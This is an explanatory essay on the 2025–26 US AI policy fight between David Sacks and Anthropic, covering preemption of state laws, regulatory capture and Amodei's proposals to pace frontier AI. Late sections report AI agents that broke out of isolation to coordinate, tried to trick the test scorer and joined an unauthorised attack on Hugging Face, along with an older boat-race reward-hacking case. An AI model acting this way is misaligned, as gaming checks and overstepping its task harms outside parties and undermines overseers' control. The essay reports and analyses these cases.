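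Sacks expected a major role for open-source models, which anyone can download, run and adapt. He wrote that they offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, and would suit customers who cared more about price and control than the best model. He wanted more American companies to make them because China had "gone all-in" on them. He also expected startups to prosper by building specialised applications on general models. People would remain necessary, he argued, because AI was "still at zero" in setting its own objectives and needed constant prompting and checking. He therefore called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself".

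Sacks qualified the post's opening line. He wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", and that the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended.

On the podcast in October, he took the point about dispersed power further and rejected the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. He argued that every consumer and business would want AI, that most of its uses were harmless, and that policymakers who had hoped to confine it to two or three companies were too late. He then asked how government should respond to the national security risk, given that the technology would spread anyway. In asking this he acknowledged a real risk, but he moved on without answering the question.

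Critics replied that his conclusion was premature. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* compared such claims to dismissing, in February 2020, a November 2019 warning about Covid because nobody you knew had caught it. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* argued that AI was still advancing fast, citing a chart by the evaluation group METR of the length of tasks AI models can complete. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, contrasted Sacks's view with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's worry that AI might eventually learn to improve itself. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, questioned the optimism about jobs, citing a survey that showed a 140% jump in layoffs that July, nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates", a loose category.

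Sacks's inference also had a gap, because similar benchmark scores show that the labs are close in capability but not how fast they are all improving. If every lab uses AI to speed up its research at about the same time, they can keep overtaking one another while the whole field accelerates. He also addressed only a narrow version of the worry, since the test results Amodei cited in June would be just as troubling in an industry of five equal companies.

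### The forecasts in late 2026

Sacks's post has held up better on who would hold power than on whether to worry. He was right that no lab would pull far ahead of the others. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, impressed Washington in July 2026, and five American labs signed the White House accord that September.

His prediction about specialisation has been less accurate. The leading labs still sell general-purpose models and compete hard for the same customers in fields like programming. The differences he noticed in 2025 look more like differences of emphasis than early specialisation.

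Open models became as important as Sacks expected, but China made the most prominent ones. He had already said in October 2025 that open source was the one part of the AI industry where America was behind, naming DeepSeek, Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. He liked having a check on big technology companies but disliked that it came from China. Strong Chinese open models disperse power, as he hoped, but they also make it harder for anyone to pace frontier development, because neither an American law nor an agreement among American labs binds the companies that make them.

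Sacks was most wrong about self-improvement, which he had treated as part of a failed forecast. AI now does a growing share of the work of building its successors, which is one of Amodei's reasons for wanting a slower pace. So far this has happened at several companies at once, so the acceleration Sacks doubted and the competition he welcomed could both be real.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 also makes Sacks's reassurance about human control look weaker. He had offered people's continuing role in directing and checking AI as a reason for calm. OpenAI's models may have been pursuing an assigned task by means nobody had approved, rather than setting their own objective in the sense he meant, but either way OpenAI had lost control of what they did.

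### From the moratorium to the executive order

After the House passed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, its supporters in the Senate rewrote it several times, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed it. Senator Ted Cruz tied the ban more closely to federal broadband grants after the Senate's parliamentarian raised concerns. The think tank argued that his new wording still put the entire $42.5 billion programme at stake, not just an extra $500 million. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then co-sponsored a compromise that cut the ban to five years, but turned against the compromise and proposed removing the ban altogether.

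The Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium on state AI regulation from the bill on 1 July 2025, during a 27-hour session (Inside Privacy, *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*). Cruz voted against his own measure, leaving Thom Tillis of North Carolina as its only supporter (MeriTalk, *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*).

Sacks called the moratorium "well intentioned" and blamed its defeat on Republican anger at technology companies over censorship, particularly during the Covid pandemic. He thought Republicans were hurting themselves, since Democratic states were writing most of the rules. Blackburn's comments partly supported his explanation of the defeat. She had said the provision could let "Big Tech" go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", but also that Congress couldn't block the states until it had passed protections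 of its own. Most Republican governors had signed a letter against the moratorium, and PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported that Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who led them, called the vote a victory for states' rights.

The administration then tried other approaches. Three weeks after the vote, the White House published its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), with an introduction signed by Sacks and two other officials. The plan said that AI-related federal money should not go to states with "burdensome" AI rules, but that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws". Its effect would depend largely on which laws officials considered prudent. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan* called the policy a "soft moratorium" because the plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding on funding.

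On 20 November, Republicans in Congress made a late attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, noted that they hadn't made the text public. The attempt failed in early December, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order, which Sacks had championed. The text in the Federal Register (2025) set several officials to work:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to create a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court.
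- The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, including any that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. States on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money.
- Other agencies had to consider making grants conditional on a state not passing such laws, or agreeing not to enforce them.
- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
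- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- Sacks and the president's science adviser had to draft a federal law to replace the state ones.

The order could not strike down a state law by itself, so it relied on lawsuits, financial pressure and eventually Congress. In an interview the next day (Insurance Journal, 2025), Sacks said the lawsuits would target the most burdensome laws and called Colorado's "probably the most excessive". He wasn't sure whether the administration would challenge California or New York. Wiener promised to fight the administration in court if it tried to enforce the order.

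Agencies were slow to carry out the order. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported in June that only the Justice Department had met its deadline, by setting up the task force on 9 January. The Commerce Department's delay also postponed the disclosure standard, because the Federal Communications Commission's 90 days began only when Commerce published its list.

### What federal law Sacks would accept

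Sacks repeatedly said he wanted one national standard. In a post on 8 December 2025, he called the plan a question of jurisdiction and denied that it was an amnesty or a moratorium. He argued that if a company develops a model in one state, trains it in another, runs it in a third and delivers it over the internet, "that is clearly interstate commerce", which the Constitution puts under federal control. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy site, quoted the passage at length.

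He described the standard mainly by what it would protect. Benzinga's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Supports President's 'One Rulebook' For The Technology* (2025) listed his "4 C's": child safety, communities, creators and censorship. He added competitiveness to these, and he wanted models to be truthful and free of ideological bias. States would keep their laws on child safety and on local AI infrastructure such as data centres, and the executive order exempted state governments' own use of AI.

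None of the four C's covers the catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses. On the podcast, Sacks listed those risks as cyberattacks, biological threats and models acting autonomously, which he called "the Terminator scenario". He described the reporting duties as "quite nebulous". The disclosure standard in the executive order came closer to what Amodei wanted, since both would have created a single national transparency rule. But the order only told the commission to decide whether to have a standard, and didn't specify what developers would have to disclose.

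When a co-host told Sacks in October to come up with something good, he answered, "Well, we will." The White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 20 March, six days before he gave up the czar's post. It recommended that Congress make sure national security agencies have the expertise to understand what frontier models can do, and that they plan for the dangers in consultation with developers. It did not require the labs to test anything or publish the results. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the framework was not binding and that it warned Congress against vague standards and open-ended liability.

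Sacks's argument about the patchwork supports having one federal law, but not any particular level of strictness. A strict federal law would end the patchwork as completely as a mild one, provided it overrode state laws. The Carnegie Endowment thought federal regulation made most sense for model development, because the industry is national and the federal government was building expertise in it. It suggested starting with national security risks and perhaps transparency. That would support Sacks's view that the federal government should act rather than the states, and Amodei's view that government action is needed.

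Some of Sacks's arguments would also count against a federal law. He said that legislators were "just making things up" because nobody agreed on what the rules were for, and that existing law already covered many of the harms, since a cyberattack is a crime whether or not the attacker uses AI. Early rules may lock in bad guesses, a fear Anthropic shared in 2025. But if nobody yet knows what to regulate, requiring the companies that know most to publish their test results seems a sensible way to find out.

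Sacks's fear of government power is harder to reconcile with his proposal for a single federal rulebook. In August he had warned against government and companies combining to control what people could say. A federal rulebook would give whoever governs in Washington more influence over AI than any state has, and some conservatives worried about how a future Democratic administration would use it. Sacks answered that California already had the most market power of any state. Without a federal law, he argued, its politicians would shape everyone's AI, and protections passed by Republican states would have little effect.

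The more immediate disagreement was about what should happen until Congress acted. The executive order directed officials to act against state laws "until such a national standard exists", so a state could lose its rules before a national standard replaced them. Sacks thought the delay would do more harm if states kept legislating, because companies would have to adapt to dozens of sets of rules that Congress might later override. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii who planned a bill to repeal the order, agreed that Congress had to act quickly but said that states "must be allowed to act in the public interest in the meantime".

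## The charge of regulatory capture, and what each side stands to gain

Sacks doubted Anthropic's motives as well as its policies. On 14 October 2025, two months before Trump signed the executive order, he accused the company of using fear to win rules that would hurt its competitors. Critics have made the same accusation about Anthropic's later proposals, some of which are far stricter than the transparency laws Sacks had in mind.

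### The quarrel of October 2025

The quarrel began with *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), a speech that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, gave in Berkeley and published on 13 October. Clark compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but Clark argued that people who look hard at AI find "a real and mysterious creature".

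Clark said that labs grow their systems more than they design them, so nobody fully understands the result. Anthropic's newest model sometimes behaved as though it knew it was an AI system. AI was also writing some of the code for its successors, though he didn't think it was improving itself yet. He recalled a program that he and Amodei had written about at OpenAI in 2016. It was supposed to win a boat race, but it was rewarded for its score, so it steered in circles to collect points, repeatedly setting the boat on fire, and never finished the race.

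Clark's policy requests were mild by comparison. He wanted the public to force labs to share economic data, monitor their products' effects on mental health and publish details of misaligned systems, but he didn't ask for licences or slower development. But one passage gives Sacks's reading some support. Clark urged his audience to share their worries with far more people, predicted "some crisis", and said that a crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". This political strategy relies partly on fear, although someone who sincerely expected a crisis would probably recommend it too.

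Sacks made his accusation while quoting Clark's post about the essay (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). He added that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch reported. This second claim is hard to sustain because, by Sacks's own count, the states had introduced more than a thousand AI bills that year, and the Colorado law he most disliked dealt with discrimination, not the dangers Clark described.

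Clark replied on X that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and shown it the importance of a federal standard, Gizmodo reported. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he called the attack "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and hoped they would keep AI from being regulated as restrictively as he thought nuclear power had been. That is a self-interested reason to want regulation, but any AI company, including a small one, could share it.

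Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist and former PayPal colleague of Sacks, then called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his firm, Greylock, had invested in it. According to Nolan, Sacks answered that Hoffman was "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and Elon Musk endorsed Sacks's reply. Hoffman and Musk both had a stake in the dispute, Hoffman through Greylock's investment and Musk because he ran a competing lab, xAI.

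Amodei answered on 21 October. He wrote that Anthropic worked with tens of thousands of startups and that "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us". He also pointed to the revenue threshold in SB 53, noting that Anthropic had proposed an early version of it. His first point answers only part of the charge, because Anthropic's interest in having more startups that buy Claude does not extend to startups that train competing models. The threshold is the better defence because it applies to both kinds of startup.

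### How to recognise capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, though people usually assume that governments impose it to protect the public. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each established company but cost each customer only a few dollars, so the companies lobby hard and the customers barely notice. Stigler thought industries would seek subsidies, barriers to new entrants and curbs on substitutes, as when butter producers tried to suppress margarine. He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where railways carried freight over long distances and trucks could hardly compete.

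This theory does not require anyone to lie. In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both favoured bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because the bans sent them customers. Clark and Amodei could believe everything they say about AI and still favour rules that happen to protect Anthropic. They could also exaggerate the danger while proposing rules that protect nobody.

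The theory suggests four questions to ask about any rule that a company supports:

- Who pays for it? A rule is suspect if it costs competitors more, in proportion to their size, than it costs the company that lobbied for it.
- Who is exempt? An exemption for small companies removes the simplest way of burdening them.
- Do rivals oppose it? If a rule protects all the established companies, they should all want it.
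- Does the company accept burdens itself? A company that only wants an advantage will avoid costs it isn't already paying.

The effect of a disclosure law depends heavily on its exemptions. Suppose, using invented figures, that a law costs each company it covers $5 million a year for staff, tests and lawyers.

| Company | Annual revenue | Cost of complying | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | $7 billion | $5 million | 0.07% |
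| Small lab without an exemption | $100 million | $5 million | 5% |
| Small lab with an exemption | $100 million | Nothing | 0% |

Without the exemption, the law burdens the small lab 70 times as heavily as the large one, and the large lab might lobby for the law for that reason alone. The exemption reverses the effect on competition because only the large lab then bears the burden, even though the duties are the same. This is why Sacks and Amodei argue so much about thresholds.

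The example leaves out what each company already does. A lab that already tests its models and publishes the results might spend only $500,000 more under the law, while an equally large rival starting from nothing would spend the full $5 million. A law that exempts every startup can therefore still favour one large lab over another.

### The charge against disclosure rules

Nearly all startups pay nothing under SB 53, which weakens Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic's rivals OpenAI, Google and Meta would also have shared in any protection from startups, yet none of them publicly backed the bill. OpenAI said only after it had passed that it could "live with it", according to The Decoder.

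The law does less well on burdens because, by Amodei's own account, it required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing. Anthropic may have wanted an advantage over other large labs, which had more to change. The money involved is too small to matter to a company like Google, but the publicity might matter, because a lab that tests carelessly has more to lose from disclosure. The law is partly meant to create this kind of advantage, and if careful labs gain customers because the public can see which labs are careful, the public benefits too.

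Anthropic probably did expect to benefit from SB 53, but not, as Sacks had alleged, at the expense of startups. His better argument was that modest laws would lead to harsher ones, and by mid-2026 Anthropic was proposing a harsher law itself.

### The charge against approval regimes

Anthropic's plan of June 2026, which would let the government block dangerous models, gave the charge more substance. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compared it to letting brand-name drugmakers design a generic-drug approval process so expensive that no generics reach the market. The comparison is fair as far as competition goes, because open models are cheap substitutes for the closed ones Anthropic sells, as generics are for branded drugs.

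An approval regime delays companies as well as costing them money. If the two labs in the example must each wait three months for permission to release a model, the large lab can go on selling its existing models in the meantime. If the small lab has no other product and enough cash to last a year, it spends a quarter of that cash waiting. Exempting small companies wouldn't fully solve this, since a regulator can't sensibly ignore a dangerous model just because a small company made it. A newcomer good enough to threaten Anthropic would probably still need approval.

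Open models raise a similar difficulty. A developer can't recall an open model once people have copied it, so a regulator has a good safety reason to examine it carefully before release. Anthropic could also gain commercially from that scrutiny, because a developer that gives its model away may earn nothing from it to pay for the tests.

In July, after Kimi K3 had shown how capable Chinese open models had become, Sacks pressed this point in an argument over intellectual property rather than safety. He objected to labelling Chinese open models as tainted by theft, and said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He cited Thinking Machines, a startup founded by Mira Murati, and Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Both had further trained an earlier Kimi model on their own data. Startups like these would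 suffer if such models became unusable in America, even if every law exempted the startups by name.

In August the investor Gavin Baker said on Sacks's podcast that people he trusted had told him Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Kahn reported that Sacks called the alleged remark "hubristic", repeated the capture charge and later pointed out that Amodei had not personally denied making the remark. Baker's account was second-hand and he named no sources, so it deserves little weight.

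Replying to the charge that month, Amodei argued that AI concentrates power whether or not anyone regulates it, because training and running good models takes so much computing power. Open models help only partly, he wrote, since whoever has the most chips can still do the most with them. Compliance costs little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to train a frontier model, so a reporting requirement is unlikely to keep a newcomer out. But the same reasoning doesn't justify a long wait for approval, which would make an already expensive market even more expensive to enter.

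Amodei said he wanted rules that would "leave room" for open models while dealing with their particular risks. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also supported a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. This model is unlikely to reassure someone worried about capture, because the brokers pay for FINRA and have seats on its board.

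The rivals test is also less favourable to Anthropic here than it was with SB 53. Karpf noted that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded warmly to Amodei's September essay on pacing. Under Stigler's theory, agreement among the leading companies is grounds for suspicion, and Sacks treated it that way when he accused supporters of an antitrust exemption of wanting a cartel. But the companies would also agree if they had all become worried about the same thing. Many of their employees had signed the July petition on pacing, though some of them presumably own shares in the companies.

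Some facts count against the charge of capture. When Anthropic proposed giving the federal government power to block models, it was already in conflict with that government. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court found in August that the government had retaliated against the company, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. A company seeking a friendly regulator would be unlikely to choose this government unless it expected to outlast the administration. And if Anthropic is ahead, its models would often be the first to face a new test, giving its rivals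 time to catch up.

The leak of Anthropic's draft bill in October weakened the company's case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill stronger than the main bill in Congress in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure it was better than no law, given how many state laws it would override. He wants more regulation, and he complained that the bill required too little of Anthropic. Sacks complained in the same month that it would eventually cover too many other companies. A bill with both faults would come fairly close to what capture theory predicts.

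### What Anthropic and Sacks stand to gain

Anthropic has a large financial interest in AI policy. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, and on 26 October it published the prospectus for a planned Nasdaq listing. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). It took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone and had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

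Doescher (2026) argued in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that these sums explain the politics. In her view, Anthropic needs the AI industry to remain an oligopoly unless its own revenue keeps accelerating. This is a plausible account of Anthropic's interest, because investors who buy shares at a valuation near a trillion dollars are betting on large future profits, which cheap competitors would reduce.

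If political spending is a sign of regulatory capture, both sides show it. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Other AI interests were spending more to oppose strict AI laws. One group, Leading the Future, had raised over $100 million from backers including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

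The timing of the share sale also drew comment. Anthropic confidentially filed its draft prospectus on 1 June. Three days later, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic's research institute argued that the world should keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. The New Republic, a left-wing magazine, mocked Amodei that month for offering to save the public from products that were making him rich.

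A pause would be a strange way to raise Anthropic's share price, especially given its prospectus. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement and that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. Yet Amodei had already called for slower development in September, before the prospectus came out, and his 30 November principles for federal legislation included a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Such a limit would be a real burden on Anthropic because it would constrain the plan the company is presenting to investors. But it would also bind the rivals Anthropic fears, and a leader has less to lose than its pursuers from a rule that slows everybody.

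*The New York Times* reported on 30 November 2025 that Sacks had kept 708 technology investments while serving as AI and crypto czar, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI that his policies could help. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the White House had granted him two ethics waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. The newspaper noted that the waivers did not include the value of his remaining stakes.

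Sacks denied any conflict of interest. He called the article a "nothing burger" and said that his side had rebutted its accusations in detail before publication. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that working for the government had cost him money. The number of his investments doesn't prove a conflict, because many software startups had some tie to AI by 2025, and a small stake in each of several hundred companies may be worth less than a large stake in one.

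Still, Sacks's holdings give him a financial interest that closely matches his policies. Startups that build products on other companies' models do best when models are cheap, open models are plentiful and rules on the use of AI are few, and he has argued for all of this. Capture theory applies to removing rules as much as to creating them. An investor who helps write national policy for the industry he invests in is a more familiar example of capture than a company that lobbies from outside and then ends up in court against the government. Sacks's defenders can reply that his policies help thousands of companies he has no stake in, and Amodei can make a similar argument about SB 53.

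### When a motive counts as evidence

None of this shows who is right about AI. If Amodei argues that labs will cut back on safety when competition gets fierce, people can examine his premises without knowing what he owns. The same is true of Sacks's claim that fifty sets of rules burden small companies. Someone with a stake in the outcome can still make a sound argument, and often knows the subject better than anyone else.

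A motive matters more when people have to take somebody's word for something. Suppose, using invented figures, that a disinterested expert would have a 90% chance of warning of catastrophe if the danger were real, and a 10% chance if it were not. A listener who hears the warning should multiply the odds of danger by nine. If the expert's company profits from such warnings, so that he would have a 60% chance of giving one even if there were no danger, the listener should multiply the odds by only 1.5. The motive makes the warning much weaker evidence of danger, but doesn't make it evidence of safety. The same reasoning applies to reassurance from an investor who profits when people stop worrying.

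Lawfare took roughly this view of Amodei, advising policymakers to consider what he says while remembering that his "skin in the game" may affect his analysis. This caution is most useful when he describes things only people inside a lab can see, such as how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It matters less for the Hugging Face incident, which happened at a competitor and which OpenAI has acknowledged.

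Amodei and Clark wrote about the burning boat in 2016, more than four years before they founded Anthropic, so they are unlikely to have invented their fears to help the company. Albergotti, who had spent years weighing corporate claims, concluded in October 2025 that the two men "aren't faking it". He also quoted the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's staff were sincere but called its mission hypocritical, arguing that when a company known for safety builds AI, it seems acceptable for anyone to do so.

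Anthropic's prospectus is weaker evidence of its sincerity than it looks. It warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz thought the document actually played down the danger, mentioning extinction only briefly and treating the problem of controlling AI as fairly ordinary. If he is right, that counts against the charge that Anthropic is simply selling fear, since the share sale would have been a good opportunity to do so. But a company that believed its own warnings might also have been expected to give them more space.

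### Karpf's criticism from the other direction

Dave Karpf, who writes about politics and the history of technology, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks this makes little difference. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he wrote that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". While Sacks fears that Anthropic will get rules that are too strict, Karpf fears that it will ask only for rules it can live with, and so get rules too weak to restrain it.

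Karpf's evidence is partly Anthropic's behaviour. Amodei's worries led him to call for a slower industry in September but not to delay the share sale, and Anthropic was reportedly preparing to tell investors that its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion. Karpf also argued that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they hindered it.

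Karpf applied this to embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf answered that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines, whereas Anthropic was inviting evaluators in by choice. He also asked who would pay them, since Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicted that evaluators earning a fifth as much as Anthropic's staff would eventually apply to join them, and that the money to match staff salaries would probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He thought the arrangement looked more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001, than like bank supervision.

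The argument about pay is strong and would apply to some extent even to evaluators required by law. The argument about the share sale is weaker, because delaying the sale would not have made any model safer and Anthropic already had plenty of money to keep building. A better test of Amodei's priorities is whether Anthropic would slow its own research while its rivals carried on, and Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that it would not.

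"Cannot be aligned" also goes too far. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which would be slow to trust it again after a serious accident, so caution often serves profit. The two conflict when caution would make Anthropic fall behind its competitors, and Karpf is right that a promise is least reliable then.

He concludes that government should write the rules against the industry's wishes. He argues that the companies would slow themselves down if government held them liable for harms such as hacking and enforced the rules strictly. He doubts that they will ever demand harsh penalties for themselves. Anthropic's June plan is a partial counterexample, since it included penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue, which would hit Anthropic harder as it grew. It is unclear whether the company would still support them in a bill that was about to pass.

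## Amodei's 2026 proposal to slow frontier development

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of slowing AI down much was "fundamentally untenable", partly because authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democracies held back. By September he was asking those companies to slow down. He developed this position in three essays: *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and a sequel on 30 November.

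### From disclosure to binding tests

In the June essay, Amodei said he had until then asked only for disclosure because he didn't know what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. He thought detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created paperwork and missed the real risks.

By June Amodei thought the risks were clear enough. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability, he wrote, had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration tests and can ground. A qualified outside body would test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He wanted the government to be able to block models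 only over these four dangers, with safeguards against political favouritism, which Anthropic had reason to worry about after its fight with the administration.

The plan did not limit how fast a lab could go, as long as its models passed. Amodei wrote that AI might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, and that government might then need stronger measures, but he thought it was too early to design them.

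Anthropic separately raised the idea of a slowdown that month in *When AI builds itself*, which reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). The labs would also need a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think this was "a genuine call to slow down". His doubt was reasonable, because a company that sets such conditions can continue at full speed until everyone else agrees. Amodei partly answered this doubt in September, when he promised to take one step without waiting for anyone else.

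### AI that speeds up AI research

Amodei gave two reasons in September for wanting a slower pace, the first of which was recursive self-improvement. A lab's models write code, run experiments and suggest improvements. A better model does this faster, so the lab finishes the next model sooner, and that model speeds up the work again. If capabilities improve twice as fast but safety research does not speed up, models will make two years' worth of progress during a one-year safety project.

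In June, the evidence that AI was speeding up AI development was fairly thin. Anthropic's figure for code measured how much its engineers wrote, which is a poor guide to how much its models improved. By November, METR, an outside evaluation group, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had recently said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research, and that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

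These findings make it hard to deny that AI is accelerating its own development, but they don't show that this is about to run out of control. Amodei wrote in November that AI could not yet build its successors without people. The figures also don't cover safety research, which AI may be speeding up too. Acceleration is a reason to slow down only if AI speeds up safety work less than capability work. That seems likely, since much safety work consists of people trying to understand what a model is doing, but nobody has measured this the way METR measured capabilities.

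### The Hugging Face incident

Amodei's other reason was the July attack by OpenAI's agents, AI systems that work through long tasks by themselves. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine what the agents had done, and they published the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. A mistake in the test made some of the tasks impossible. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They spent most of their effort trying to find a way to trick the program that scored the test. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, even though they recognised that the attack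 was outside their assigned tasks. Some agents risked their own scores to run experiments that would help the others.

METR's findings support most of what Amodei wrote about the incident. He called the agents a "fanatically devoted collective" that sacrificed themselves for the group, which is dramatic but fairly close to METR's account. He was slightly imprecise in describing the targets as unrelated to the task, since the agents were looking for clues about the test they were taking. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, also noted in a shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They were extremely persistent in pursuing a passing score. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening.

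OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, and the investigators had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable. They also didn't examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate. Someone could therefore accept everything METR found and conclude that OpenAI needed better security, without agreeing with Amodei that the whole industry needed to slow down.

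Amodei answered that similar but less serious incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, so he didn't think OpenAI was unusually careless. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast is the least certain part of his case. METR investigated what the agents did in July but didn't estimate what later ones might do. Still, the incident shows that a leading lab was running agents it could not adequately supervise, which is a good reason for it to improve its supervision before making the agents more capable.

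### What the extra time is for

Amodei has long thought that the value of a pause depends mainly on how the time is used. He wrote that studying the weak models of 2023 to learn how advanced AI goes wrong would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria", but he called the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believed that if a slowdown delayed critical capabilities by even a year or two, and researchers spent the time on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), they could greatly reduce the risk.

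This is a good argument about research, but it overlooks legislators, who could have used extra time in 2023 even if researchers couldn't. In June, Amodei had complained that Congress can take several years to act and that early policies were at least a year behind the technology. In September he welcomed pacing partly because it would give the public more time to deliberate.

A lab could also put more effort into safety without slowing capability research. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled a lab that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the lab shifts computing power from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed was 75%, this shift cut it to 51%. If the chance was 25%, the shift cut it to 14%.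 The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most about one percentage point more.

On these numbers, a lab could get nearly all the benefit by serving fewer customers. But Gan's starting probabilities are assumptions, and the regulator in the model limits how long any capability may be delayed. The model is therefore a weak test of a slowdown lasting a year or two, which would give people more time to think as well as more chips to use.

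According to Constantin, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others in November. It also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

### The three steps of September

Amodei wanted to begin with embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to adopt immediately. They would check whether a lab kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. He called this the key step for verification, since nobody can rely on a lab's promise to slow down without a way to check it.

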